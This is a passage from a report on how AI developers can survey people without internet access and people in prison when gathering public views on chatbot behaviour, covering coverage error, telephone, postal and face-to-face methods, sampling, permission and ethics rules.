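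### What the overall figure leaves out

A survey that misses a group provides no information about that group, even when the omission barely changes the overall figure. In the example with 5% missing, a developer could report 40% agreement and be wrong by only about 1 point, without knowing that agreement in the missing group was 17%. This matters most for rules that mainly affect that group. If a developer wants to know how a chatbot should answer prisoners' questions about their rights, even an accurate figure for the whole public is of little use.

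Including the group in an ordinary sample may not tell researchers much about its views. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about ten of its members, and the margin of error for that group will be about 30 points. To describe the group's views, researchers would have to recruit extra members, then give each member less weight in the overall figure.

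Some principles may also never come to a vote because the people who would have proposed them are absent. No formula can estimate this loss because there are no votes to count. Polis is designed to give participants more power over the agenda, but few use it. In the Uber consultation, about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants wrote all of the statements. If a group had 20 members among the participants and each had the same 5% chance of writing a statement, the probability that none of them would write one is 36%, compared with 100% if the group is absent.

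Such a principle might have been popular with everyone else. Joan, who has no internet access, might suggest that a chatbot helping someone find a public service should give a telephone number as well as a web address. Many people who look up information for their parents would probably agree, but people who do everything online may not think of it.

Collective Constitutional AI shows that asking more people can add principles that a developer's constitution lacks. The public's constitution included a principle about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's had no specific focus on accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test about disability. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on accessibility may explain why bias fell more for disability than for most other categories.

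Better ways of selecting statements would not solve this problem. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) discusses how an algorithm could choose a small set of ideas that fairly represents all participants, but such an algorithm can only choose from ideas that someone has proposed.

Organisers can add ideas through the seed statements they write before voting begins. Huang's team wrote 21, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. A developer could instead interview members of groups it expects to miss and use their suggestions as seeds. This doesn't require a large sample. If 10% of a group would raise a certain idea, a developer that interviewed 20 randomly chosen members would have an 88% chance of hearing it.

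## What do people without internet access think about AI, and how can they be asked?

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that about 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, do not use the internet in 2026 (ITU, 2026). Little research has been done on what these people think about AI. The most detailed comes from the UK, where few people are offline and most of those are old. A 30-year-old farmer in a low-income country may have quite different views from a British pensioner, and far more offline people are like the farmer.

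### Who is offline

The biggest gap in internet use is between rich and poor countries. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82% of people in cities are online, compared with 63% in the countryside.

Africa has the lowest share of internet users of any region, at 42% in 2026, according to Life.ru's *Четверть человечества до сих пор живёт без интернета* (2026), a Russian news article about ITU's estimates. Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, are all between 87% and 93%. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts the Arab States at 70% and Asia-Pacific at 77% in 2025. Asia-Pacific probably still has more people offline than Africa, because its population is far larger.

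ITU revises these estimates as new data arrive. It put internet use in low-income countries at 23% in 2025 and 32% in 2026, but most of that increase probably comes from better data rather than new users.

Men are more likely to be online than women (79% compared with 74%). ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) reports that Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States have reached parity, so the gap comes from the other regions. In those regions, an online panel can still fill its quota of women, but only with women who have internet access.

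ITU's global figures by age are less informative because they divide people into only two groups. Among people aged 15 to 24, 86% are online, compared with 74% of everyone else, a group that combines small children with middle-aged and old people. Because ITU counts the whole population, some of the 2 billion people offline are too young for any survey.

### Having a signal but not using it

Most offline people could connect if they had a device, the money and the skills. According to ITU, 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's trade body, estimates that 3.1 billion people live in areas with mobile internet coverage but don't use it. It calls this the "usage gap".

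The gap is widest in Africa. AllAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) reports GSMA figures showing that networks cover 92% of the population but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device. GSMA attributes this partly to device costs, limited digital skills and a lack of local content. ITU's figure for internet use is much higher, at 42%, partly because ITU does not require people to own the device. Some of the difference is probably people who go online with a relative's phone or a shared computer, and they may be unable to join an online panel or answer a survey in private.

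In the UK, cost matters less. DSIT (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked adults who did not use the internet, along with some who wanted to use it more, what stopped them. They could give several reasons:

- 39% lacked the skills or knowledge.
- 35% preferred to do things in person or by telephone.
- 31% could ask someone else to do online tasks for them.
- 30% worried about scams or harmful content.
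- 13% found it too expensive.
- 5% had poor coverage where they lived.

Among British people aged 65 or over, 17% did not go online and did not want to, while only 2% were offline and wanted to go online. Free internet access would therefore bring few of them into an online survey. It might work much better in a country where people want to go online but can't afford a phone. The 31% who rely on someone else are also hard to survey online, because a daughter who fills in a web survey for her father may give her own opinions.

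### A telephone survey of digitally disengaged people in the UK

The UK government has run a tracker survey on data and AI since 2021, with a separate telephone sample of people whom online surveys tend to miss, a group DSIT calls "digitally disengaged". DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports on the fourth wave, for which the research company Savanta interviewed 4,947 adults online and 200 by telephone in July and August 2024.

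| Question | Online | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on society | 43% | 43% |
| AI will have a negative impact on society | 33% | 34% |
| AI will have a positive impact on me | 39% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative impact on me | 29% | 51% |
| Trust the National Health Service (NHS) to act in my best interest | 85% | 80% |
| Trust academic researchers to do so | 76% | 42% |
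| Trust pharmaceutical researchers to do so | 68% | 38% |
| Trust social media companies to do so | 33% | 6% |

The two groups had almost the same expectations for society but very different ones for themselves, which doesn't look like general hostility to technology. Someone who rarely uses the internet gains little from a chatbot, but may lose out if a bank or a doctor's surgery replaces its staff with one. In the same telephone interviews, 88% were concerned that organisations' use of data would prevent some people from accessing services.

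These results suggest subjects on which digitally disengaged people might differ from internet users, such as whether an AI system that answers a company's telephone should always offer to connect the caller to a person. A developer that surveyed only people online might never think to ask about these subjects. The results don't show how digitally disengaged people want a chatbot to behave.

The trust figures also matter for recruitment. A letter from a university may impress online respondents much more than it impresses people like Joan. Both groups trusted the NHS most, and their trust in it differed only slightly. People who trust an organisation won't necessarily answer its surveys, but a developer could test whether an invitation from a health service or local charity gets more replies than one from a technology company.

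### How reliable the telephone figures are

Only 77 people answered the question about AI's impact. If they had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 17% figure would be about 8 percentage points, or a range of roughly 9% to 25%. Even the top of that range is well below the 39% online, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the sample was too small to compare subgroups such as men and women.

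The number is so low because Savanta put the question only to telephone respondents who were aware of AI, while the online figures cover all respondents. Like the familiarity filter in Collective Constitutional AI, this restriction left out the people who knew least about AI, though they are a large part of the group the telephone survey was meant to represent.

The 200 respondents also came from a list of named contacts supplied by a company called TeamSearch. A person's chance of being on such a list is unknown, and someone without a telephone number could not be on it. Savanta set quotas and weighted the results to match the digitally excluded population in a 2022 survey by the UK's financial regulator. This corrected the balance of characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, but people on the list may still differ from others of the same age.

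"Digitally disengaged" does not mean offline, either. To qualify, people had to agree with three of five statements, or say that they didn't do the activity in question:

- They don't tend to use email.
- They don't feel comfortable with tasks such as online banking.
- They feel more comfortable shopping in person than online.
- They find devices such as smartphones difficult.
- They usually get help from family and friends with the internet.

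Someone who uses a few websites every week could easily qualify by preferring shops, disliking online banking and asking a son for help. People who never go online might view AI more negatively than the people surveyed by telephone, or their views might be less definite.

DSIT advises caution in comparing the two groups because one answered on a screen and the other by telephone. In the telephone interviews, 70% identified the environmental impact of data processing as a risk. The online figure was 12%, but DSIT describes this as the share who considered it among the *greatest* risks. It seems that online respondents chose from a list, while interviewers asked telephone respondents about each risk in turn. People usually endorse many more items when asked about each one separately, so much of this gap may be due to the question format rather than internet use. The questions about AI's impact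 are safer to compare because both groups answered on the same scale from 0 to 10.

Results from earlier waves are another reason for caution. In 2022, 64% of the telephone group expected AI to have a positive impact on society. In 2023, most expected a negative or neutral impact, according to *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the third-wave report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which ran the survey at the time. Opinion may have changed after ChatGPT appeared, but DSIT also changed the question for the fourth wave, and samples this small vary a good deal by chance.

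The tracker appears to have had no fifth wave so far. In early 2025 Savanta used the same two-part design for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. ICO (2025) reports 8,019 online interviews and 500 by telephone, mainly about data privacy. This shows that a telephone sample can be more than twice as large as the tracker's. To ask everyone in such a sample about AI, a developer would have to drop the awareness condition and explain the subject first.

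### A postal survey with a paper option

DSIT used a different design for its first Public Engagement Survey, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It drew 83,694 addresses at random from the Royal Mail's address file and sent each a letter inviting up to four adults to answer online. Anyone could request a paper questionnaire. DSIT also enclosed paper questionnaires with the second reminder to the most deprived fifth of addresses, to homes where it expected every resident to be 65 or over, and to a random selection of others.

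Online, 28,575 people answered, and 3,600 answered on paper. DSIT removed 1,477 responses after quality checks, leaving 30,698, which it estimates is 21% of the adults living at the sampled addresses. Anyone living at an address in the file could be selected, whether or not they used the internet, so the sample is much more reliable than one drawn from a purchased contact list. But about four in five adults at the sampled addresses did not take part, and offline people may have been especially likely to ignore a letter that began by asking them to visit a website.

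Overall, 95% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months. The figure was 78% among people aged 75 to 84 and 46% among those aged 85 or over. If offline people were less likely to reply, the true figures are somewhat lower.

Nearly everyone (97%) had heard of AI, but how much people said they knew about it varied widely by age. Among 16- to 19-year-olds, 84% reported knowing "a lot" or "a fair amount" about it, compared with 9% of people aged 85 or over. In the oldest group, 8% had used generative AI in the last three months, compared with 59% of all adults.

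Attitudes also differed by age. People between 25 and 54 most often named freeing up time as a benefit of AI for society. Those aged 65 to 74 most often chose tackling crime, and those aged 75 to 84 chose better diagnosis and treatment of illness. Among those aged 85 and over, the most common answer was "don't know" (37%). In this oldest group, 75% were concerned about harmful AI-generated content, compared with 88% of the public as a whole.

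DSIT's report gives these results by age but not by internet use or by whether people answered on paper. Age is a rough substitute for internet use, since nearly half of the oldest group is online and some younger people are not. With 3,600 paper questionnaires, researchers could probably compare people who never go online with internet users of the same age, which would help separate the effect of being offline from that of age.

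The paper form was also shorter. DSIT left out questions with complicated routing, where the answer to one question determines which comes next. One of these was about why people hadn't used generative AI. Online, 44% of non-users said they preferred doing things without AI, and 32% said they didn't know enough about it. But the 14% of surveyed non-users who answered on paper never saw the question. They probably have the least internet access of the non-users, and their reasons may well be different. A developer that offers a paper form should make sure the most important questions work on paper, even if that means simplifying them for everyone.

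### Evidence from other countries

Surveys in which interviewers visit people at home are the most promising source for poorer countries. The World Risk Poll, which the polling company Gallup conducts for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers well over 100 countries and uses face-to-face interviews in many of them. Its interviewers have asked people whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Because the interviewers read the question aloud, respondents don't need internet access or the ability to read.

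A question this general can show whether offline people are more worried than their neighbours, but not what they would want from an AI system that gives farming advice by voice, or whether they think it should contradict a village elder. Developers would have to write more specific questions themselves, but they could pay to add them to an existing household survey, which would cost much less than organising new home visits in every country.

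### How much difference offline people make

In *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015), the Pew Research Center measured how survey results change when offline people are left out. Its American panel included people without internet access, who answered by post, so Pew could calculate each result with and without them. Most results hardly changed. The differences were larger for questions about technology and among older people, who were more often offline.

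Questions about AI probably resemble the technology questions more than the others. Even so, adding the 5% of British adults who had not used the internet recently would not change most averages much. In the UK tracker, the share of people who expected AI to benefit them personally differed by 22 points between the groups, and a gap of that size would shift the overall figure by about 1 point.

The error would be much larger for older people, since 54% of those aged 85 or over had not used the internet recently. A 22-point gap between people who use the internet and people who don't would make an online survey of this age group wrong by about 12 points. The real error may be smaller, because internet users of that age are probably less enthusiastic about AI than the average internet user. Still, a developer designing a chatbot for care homes or hospitals should not rely on an online sample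 of old people.

About two-thirds of people in low-income countries are offline. If their opinions differed from those of people online by 10 percentage points, the national result of an online-only survey would be off by almost 7 points.

### Ways to reach people who are offline

No method reaches everyone, and the methods with the best coverage tend to cost the most. The table compares costs only roughly, because they depend heavily on wages and distances.

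| Method | Whom it can reach | Cost per person | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper questionnaire | People with a postal address who read well | Low | No chance to explain a question; someone else may fill it in |
| Telephone interview | People with a telephone | Medium | Long answers are hard to remember; many people ignore unknown callers |
| Recorded voice call | People with a telephone, including a basic one | Very low | Many hang up; suits only a few short questions |
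| Home visit | Almost anyone who has a home | High | Some people give answers to please the interviewer |
| Lent tablet | Households willing to accept one | High at first, lower for later surveys | Needs training and support; borrowers gain experience of the internet |
| AI telephone interviewer | People with a telephone who will talk to a machine | Low once it works | May misunderstand speech; puts off people who dislike AI |
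| Community assembly | People who can attend for several hours or days | Very high | Few participants; confident speakers can dominate |

Joan reads a newspaper every day and has a landline, so a paper questionnaire or a telephone call would be enough. Paper would be better for comparing chatbot answers, since she could reread them, but a telephone interviewer could explain what a chatbot is. The researchers could do both by posting her the answers in large print and then calling to discuss them.

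Many surveys contact people in stages, starting with the cheapest method. NatCen, a British research institute, surveyed attitudes to AI in late 2024 using web questionnaires, then telephone interviews. It drew participants from a panel recruited through random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey. This avoids having to buy a contact list, but people who refuse the first study never reach the panel.

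In poorer countries, telephones reach far more people than the internet does but still miss many. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. A telephone survey there would miss the rest, except those who could borrow one. Recorded calls, which people answer by pressing keys or speaking after a tone, reduce costs and make it easier for people with low literacy to take part, but reaching people without a phone requires home visits.

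Researchers can spend less on visits by sending interviewers to only some of the people who did not respond. If they write to 1,000 addresses and 800 do not reply, they could pick 80 of the 800 at random, visit them repeatedly and count each resulting interview about ten times in the analysis. The estimate would be less precise than if they had visited all 800, but it would no longer depend on assuming that the 800 think like the 200 who replied. The method works only if most of the 80 agree to an interview.

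Lending equipment makes the most sense for a panel that will run for years. The Dutch LISS panel, which invites a random sample of households, lends a computer and an internet connection to those that have none. They can then answer the same questions as everyone else, including questions with pictures or long texts. But people who accept a computer are probably more open to technology than those who refuse, and after a year of use they may no longer think like offline people. These are serious drawbacks for a survey about AI, so researchers should at least ask the main questions before they deliver the device.

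### Interviews by an AI system

An AI telephone interviewer combines speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice. Unlike a recorded call, it can respond when someone interrupts, corrects an answer or asks it to repeat the question. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), by Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, describes two pilots with members of an established American panel. The results suggested that shorter questionnaires and a more responsive interviewer may help keep people on the line and leave them more satisfied.

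Panel members have already agreed to take surveys, so the pilots are weak evidence about how a stranger would react to such a call. Voice systems have improved since the pilots. If they work well in languages with few speakers, and with people who are old or hard to understand, they could make long telephone interviews affordable in countries where few trained interviewers speak the local language.

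AI interviewers are a risky choice for a survey about AI, however, because people who distrust AI are more likely to hang up on them. Willingness to answer would then depend on the opinion the survey measures. Those who stay on the line may also be too polite to criticise AI while talking to an AI.

A developer could check for this by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer. If more people in the AI group hang up, or if those who stay are more positive about AI, the developer should use human interviewers for this subject. It could also let anyone who reaches the AI interviewer ask for a person instead.

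### Community assemblies

In an assembly, a few dozen people meet to learn about a subject, question experts and discuss what should happen. This format suits offline people in some ways because they can try an AI system with someone beside them and change their minds over several hours. For example, Hohendanner and colleagues held sessions on generative AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany with participants who differed widely in their knowledge.

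The organisers should make sure that neither recruitment nor the meeting requires internet access. If people must register on a website or read documents online beforehand, offline people will be missing from an event that seems ideal for them. Invitations by post or in person, paper materials, transport and payment for lost wages all help. Organisers can also reserve places for people who don't use the internet, though those who come may not be typical of the rest.

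An assembly of 40 people is too small to reliably estimate what percentage of a country holds a view. Its members are also meant to learn about the subject, and as they do, they stop being typical of the public. Their conclusions suggest what people might think if they had the time and information, whereas a survey shows what people think now. Assemblies are probably most useful for finding principles and objections that developers can then put to a larger sample by telephone or on paper.

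### Asking about AI when someone has never used it

Offline people can still be informed. In the UK tracker, 49% of digitally disengaged people remembered a recent news story about the use of data, compared with 44% of the online sample. But most of what offline people know about AI comes from other people's descriptions. If an interviewer asks them how a chatbot should behave, they may base their answer on something they saw on television.

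An interviewer would do better to begin with a situation Joan knows. The interviewer might ask her to imagine calling her doctor's surgery about a new pain and speaking to a computer program that talks like a person. Should the program suggest what might be wrong, or only help her make an appointment? Should it tell her straight away that it is a machine? Joan can answer these questions from decades of experience with doctors and receptionists, without knowing how a language model works. The same approach would suit a farmer who has never seen a chatbot but often asks a shopkeeper or a neighbour for advice about seeds.

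Next, researchers should show people some actual answers. Ranking four long answers from memory is too hard by telephone, but people can manage to compare two short ones. With four answers, an interviewer can find a person's favourite in three comparisons and the complete ranking in at most five. The researchers should randomise the order so that a tendency to prefer the last answer heard cancels out across respondents. They should also include answers with mistakes or an irritating tone, because a demonstration with only good answers would be closer to an advertisement.

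Even a fair demonstration can change opinions. Asking a few general questions before and after it would show by how much. The earlier answers describe the public as it is, while the later ones are more useful for judging specific behaviour.

Interviewers should accept "don't know" as an answer to any question. They can then ask whether the question was unclear, in which case it needs rewriting, or whether the person has no preference, which is itself a finding. Interviewers who push people to choose may record preferences that did not exist before the call.

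The developer then has to compare these answers with those it collected online. If it interviewed offline people only by telephone and everyone else only on the web, it could not tell a real difference of opinion from a mode effect. It can separate the two by also interviewing some randomly chosen internet users by telephone. For example, 60% of internet users might prefer the more cautious of two medical answers when asked on the web and 66% when asked by telephone, compared with 80% of offline people asked by telephone. Of the 20-point gap between the web and offline samples, 6 points would then come from the telephone and 14 from a difference between the groups. Part of those 14 points may still reflect age or education, which the developer can examine by comparing offline people with internet users of similar age and education.

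## Can people in prison be surveyed freely and accurately?

Most people in prison are offline too, but the methods that reach other offline people often fail with them. They can't take a call from a stranger, staff may open their post, and an interviewer can't visit without permission. Researchers who get past these barriers still have to judge whether people felt free to say what they think.

About 11.7 million people are in prison on any given day, according to Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026), which uses a United Nations estimate. The total is uncertain. Published counts add up to 10.99 million, and the Institute for Crime and Justice Policy Research's *Prison populations continue to rise in many parts of the world* (2024) reaches about 11.5 million by adding estimates for detention centres in China and prison camps in North Korea.

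The US had 1,254,200 people in state and federal prisons at the end of 2023, according to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. Local jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial, had another 658,700 in mid-2024 (Zeng, 2026, *Jail Inmates in 2024*).

Together these people are about 0.7% of American adults. If their opinions differed from everyone else's by 30 percentage points, leaving them out would change a national result by only 0.2 points. Even in El Salvador, where almost 2% of the population is in prison, the error would be less than 1 point. But the error can be large for groups in which imprisonment is much more common.

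### What household surveys miss

Many official US statistics, including the unemployment rate, come from the Current Population Survey. It interviews 50,000 to 60,000 people a month, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Mass Incarceration and Education*. The survey samples people who live in households, so it excludes people in prison.

Pettit (2012) calculated in *Invisible Men* that by 2008, 37% of young Black men who had not finished high school were in prison or jail, compared with 11% of all young Black men. Household surveys, which exclude people in prison and jail, were therefore missing more than a third of the first group.

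This made Black Americans' progress in education look much better than it was. In the household data, 13.5% of young Black men had dropped out of high school in 2008. When Pettit added people in prison and jail, the figure rose to 19%. The household data also suggested that the gap between Black and white men in finishing high school had narrowed from 13.6 points in 1980 to 6.3 in 2008, according to passages from Pettit's book quoted in a blog post by Healy (2013). With prisoners included, the gap had stayed at about 11 points for most of the previous 20 years. Much of the apparent progress arose because men with little schooling were in prison or jail and so were not surveyed.

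Leaving prisoners out of surveys also distorted estimates of voter turnout. Official figures showed surprisingly high turnout among Black men who had dropped out of school. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Pettit explains that excluding prisoners removes the people least likely to vote, which raises the estimated rate.

An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by surveying only men outside prison to fill a quota for young Black men without a high school diploma. Those in prison may have had very different experiences with the police, the courts and the software that both use.

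### Asking 62,000 prisoners about politics

The Marshall Project, a nonprofit news organisation that covers criminal justice, has surveyed people in American prisons and jails about politics. Its article *How We Pulled Off A Groundbreaking Political Survey Behind Bars* describes how it ran the first survey with the online magazine Slate before the 2020 presidential election.

The Marshall Project already sent a print magazine, *News Inside*, to about 500 prisons and jails. It printed the survey on a tear-out page and enclosed a stamped envelope. It also offered a digital version through Edovo, a company whose tablets people could use in 142 facilities. The journalists had hoped for 1,000 replies, but by the time they published the first results they had received about 7,600 by tablet and more than 650 on paper. Some people photocopied the form for others who couldn't get the magazine, and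 one person copied out all the questions by hand.

In 2024 The Marshall Project switched from paper to surveys distributed through two tablet companies. More than 54,000 people in 785 prisons and jails across 45 states and the District of Columbia answered. When Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, it sent out a second survey, which about 11,500 of the earlier respondents answered.

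In The Marshall Project's *What Do We Really Know About the Politics of People Behind Bars?* (2020), 45% of white respondents supported Donald Trump and about 30% chose a Democrat, although many commentators had assumed that prisoners would overwhelmingly vote for Democrats. In a smaller follow-up later that year, with about 2,400 replies, 67% of white men and 36% of white women said they would vote for Trump (The Marshall Project's *How Do Your Political Views Compare To Those Of People Behind Bars?* (2020)).

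The assumption was less wrong in 2020 than these figures suggest. Among all respondents to the first survey, 43% chose one of ten Democrats, 30% chose Trump, and 27% either didn't know or wouldn't vote, according to Movements Against Mass Incarceration's *Survey of the Incarcerated*, a results page from an archive at Columbia and Yale universities. Democrats had more support in total, but far from the near-unanimous support that people had expected.

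By 2024 Trump was clearly ahead. News outlets reported different figures for his lead because they used different groups of respondents:

| Respondents | Democratic candidate | Trump | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first survey | Biden | 50% | 18% |
| Everyone in the second survey | Harris | 46% | 33% |
| People who answered both surveys, second answer | Harris | 44% | 35% |
| Black people who answered both, first answer | Biden | 40% | 26% |
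| Black people who answered both, second answer | Harris | 28% | 51% |

The Tacoma Daily Index's *Survey finds strong support for Trump among WA prison population* used the second row. The third row comes from The Marshall Project's *These Incarcerated People Are Excited for a Woman President* (2024), which follows the same people over time. This row best measures how many changed their minds, but people who answer two surveys are probably more interested in politics than those who answer one. Prison Legal News' *Trump Outpolled Harris in Pre-Election Survey Behind Bars* attributed these figures to "a July 2024 survey of 11,500 people", which made the survey look much smaller than it was. Confusingly, 46% is also Trump's share among political independents in The Marshall Project's *‘Trump Remains Very Popular Here’* (2024).

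### Where prisoners differ from the public

Prisoners' views on particular issues were also hard to guess. Among both Democrats and Republicans, prisoners were less likely than the public to say that George Floyd's killing by a police officer in 2020 was part of a wider problem, though one might expect them to be more critical of the police. About 74% of Democrats in prison said it was, compared with 86% of Democrats in a poll of the public. Among Republicans, it was 35% in prison and 47% outside.

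Prisoners and the public answered some questions almost identically. In 2024, 79% of Democrats both inside and outside prison thought the country was ready for a woman president, as did 34% of Republicans inside and 35% outside. In 2020, 56% of both prisoners and the public thought elected officials were handling the pandemic badly.

Prisoners and the public differed most on who would have the best chance of succeeding after early release, something prisoners see for themselves. Among the public, 70% said people convicted of nonviolent crimes, compared with 30% of prisoners. Half of the prisoners thought people convicted of violent crimes had an equal chance. One woman who had spent 25 years in prison wrote that the few violent offenders she had seen go home had not come back. The Marshall Project notes that research on reoffending supports the prisoners' view.

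These questions are about politics and crime, so they give only a hint of what prisoners would want from AI. If the pattern holds, prisoners' views may be close to everyone else's on how polite a chatbot should be, but quite different on an AI system that advises a parole board. A developer can't work out those views by imagining itself in prison.

### Who answered, and what happened to the weights

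The Marshall Project acknowledges faults in its surveys. Respondents chose to take part and may have been unusually interested in politics. In 2020, about 20% of respondents identified as Black, compared with 33% of people in state prisons, and too many respondents were in Republican-leaning states. By 2024, the Black share had risen to 26% of those who gave their race, but the sample was still whiter than the prison population.

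The racial imbalance probably didn't create Trump's lead. If 26% of the people who answered both surveys were Black, as in the full sample, then about 50% of the non-Black respondents must have chosen Trump and 29% Harris. Raising the Black share to 33% would cut Trump's lead from 9 points to about 6. Self-selection could matter more, and weighting by race would not correct it.

Many respondents also had little access to news. One person could read only the headlines on a prison tablet because the subscription cost too much, and another said staff regularly censored newspapers. About 30% had no view of Harris, then the sitting vice president, or had never heard of her. People with so little information may know even less about recent chatbots.

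The 2024 results were unweighted. The Marshall Project said at the time that David Knight, a sociologist at Columbia, was developing weights with the University of Michigan to match the sample to the prison and jail population by demographics, facility type and geography. Two years later, Columbia does not seem to have published them. The results page from Movements Against Mass Incarceration gives percentages for "over 40,000" respondents and doesn't mention weights. It puts independents at 39%, while The Marshall Project says 35%. The two organizations may have left out different people, but neither explains the difference.

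These percentages therefore describe only the people who answered. The Marshall Project advises journalists to write that half of *respondents* in a state preferred Trump, not that half of its prisoners did. The surveys are still strong evidence that prisoners don't form a single bloc, since tens of thousands of them disagreed with each other.

### A random sample of prisoners

The Bureau of Justice Statistics uses a much better design for its Survey of Prison Inmates. For the 2016 survey, statisticians drew a random sample of prisons, giving larger prisons a higher chance of selection. They then drew people at random from each prison's full list, and interviewers met them face to face. Of the 370 eligible prisons in the sample, 364 took part. About 24,800 people completed an interview, roughly 70% of those eligible. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, has used the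 results as nationally representative data on people in state prisons.

Giving larger prisons a higher chance may look unfair to people in small ones, but the second step can cancel it out. If researchers draw *a* prisons and interview *b* people in each, a person in prison *i* has this chance of selection:

chance = (a × Nᵢ ÷ N) × (b ÷ Nᵢ) = a × b ÷ N

Here Nᵢ is the number of people in that prison and N is the number in all prisons. A prison with 2,000 people is twice as likely to enter the sample as one with 1,000, but each person in it is then half as likely to get an interview. Nᵢ cancels out, so everyone has the same chance of being interviewed. The actual survey is more complicated, partly because it has to interview enough women to report on them separately.

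Sampling in two steps saves a great deal of travel but costs some precision, because people in the same prison share staff, rules and food, and may have similar opinions as a result. Statisticians measure this similarity with a number called the intraclass correlation, ρ:

effective sample size = interviews ÷ (1 + (b − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a developer interviews 20 people in each of 50 prisons, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.05. The 1,000 interviews are then about as precise as 513 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to 4. They would still be a better guide to what prisoners in general think than the survey of 54,000 volunteers, which has no meaningful margin of error. The volunteer survey is more useful for finding ideas, because thousands of people wrote comments in their own words.

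The cheapest way to get such a sample would be to add a few questions about AI to a Department of Justice survey of people in prison. But the department also runs the federal prisons, so some people may be less frank with its interviewers than with a university's.

Researchers can also ask prisoners and households the same questions. A US study of adult skills did so in 2014, and Wildra (2017) used it to show that prisoners were more mistrustful and felt more alienated from politics. This avoids comparing a prison survey with a separate poll, which may have used different wording.

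### Getting permission

The first obstacle to surveying people in prison is getting permission. *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026) counts 1,566 state prisons, 98 federal prisons and 3,116 local jails in the US. One state department can open all of its prisons to researchers, but counties and cities run most jails, and each can refuse. Refusals may also bias the results, because wardens of prisons in bad condition have more reason to keep researchers out.

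Some organisations have a legal right to enter prisons. New York law makes the Correctional Association of New York, a civilian oversight body, responsible for visiting and examining the state's prisons. In 2025 it distributed 31,182 surveys and received 5,731 replies, a response rate of 18.4% (Correctional Association of New York's *CANY Releases Systemwide Report on Conditions Across New York State Prisons* (2026)). An AI developer has no such right, but it could ask an oversight body to include some of the developer's questions in a survey.

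Prisons that permit a survey often offer to help with it, but if staff choose the participants, they may pick people who behave well and leave out those who complain. Researchers should ask for a complete list of people in the prison and draw the names themselves. They should also include people in solitary confinement, who may have no tablet and can't come to an interview room without an escort.

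### People who leave before the interview

Jails are harder to sample than prisons because people leave quickly. Local jails recorded 7.9 million admissions in the year to June 2024, and the average stay was 31 days, according to Zeng. If a researcher draws names from a jail's list and arrives two months later, many of those people will have gone home or moved to a prison.

A list from a single day also gives too much weight to long stays. If a jail admits two people every day, one for 3 days and one for 60, then on any given day it holds 3 short-stay people and 60 long-stay people. Short-stay people are half of those admitted but would be only about 5% of a random sample of the people present.

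If a developer wants to know how an AI system should help people during a long detention, it should sample the people in jail at the time. If it wants the views of everyone who goes to jail, it should sample new admissions over several months. It could interview many of them after release, when they no longer have to worry about a guard overhearing them.

### Monitoring and fear of reprisal

Surveys on tablets can reach tens of thousands of prisoners cheaply, but the prison or the company that supplies the tablets may be able to read what prisoners type. The Marshall Project's respondents had to trust that answering a survey on such a device wouldn't harm them. People who didn't trust this may have skipped the survey or chosen safe answers.

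This matters more when the subject is AI, because prisons increasingly use AI to watch people. Penal Reform International reports that advocates in the US object to using prisoners' phone and video calls to train models that detect criminal activity. Someone who knows this may not want to criticise AI monitoring on a device that may be monitored.

The New York survey suggests that many prisoners will criticise staff if they trust whoever is asking. Among its respondents, 34% said that staff had physically abused them and 61% said they had witnessed such abuse. But more than four in five people who received the survey did not answer, so the true share of recipients who were physically abused could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondents were abused, to 88%, if all of them were. People with the most to fear may have stayed silent, and people with the strongest grievances may have been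 keenest to reply.

Sensitive questions are usually best asked face to face, in a room where staff can see the participants but not hear them. Researchers should record answers without names and tell participants who might see their answers. Promising complete secrecy would be dishonest if the law requires the interviewer to report threats of violence. A survey about AI rarely needs to ask about crimes or named guards, so it can avoid the riskiest subjects.

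### Reading and payment

Self-completed surveys favour people who read well. In the 2020 survey, 66% of respondents had no education beyond high school, and people who struggle to read had probably already dropped out of the survey. An interviewer can read the questions aloud, or a tablet can play a recording through headphones. A translated recording also helps people whose first language is not English.

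Payment is harder to get right. In 2024 the Marshall Project offered respondents small credits to spend on games and media. Few people outside prison would spend long on a survey for such a reward, but prisoners usually earn far less than the minimum wage and have little to do. The credits may have improved the sample by attracting people who don't care about politics, or worsened the data by attracting people who clicked through without reading.

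Paying people in prison nothing isn't clearly fairer, since the developer would get for free what it pays other people for. It could pay participants a modest amount whether or not they finish the survey, and let them skip any question. It could also randomly vary the payment in a pilot. If a larger payment brings in many more people but they give more careless answers, the developer has found a reasonable upper limit on payment.

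### The US rules for research with prisoners

American researchers adopted special protections after decades of risky medical experiments on prisoners. The rules are in subpart C of the federal regulations on human research (45 CFR 46) and cover studies that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds. Under these rules, "prisoner" includes people in jail awaiting trial.

An ethics board must approve such a study, and at least one of its members must be a prisoner or someone able to represent prisoners. Most members must have no other connection with the prison. The board has to confirm, among other things, that:

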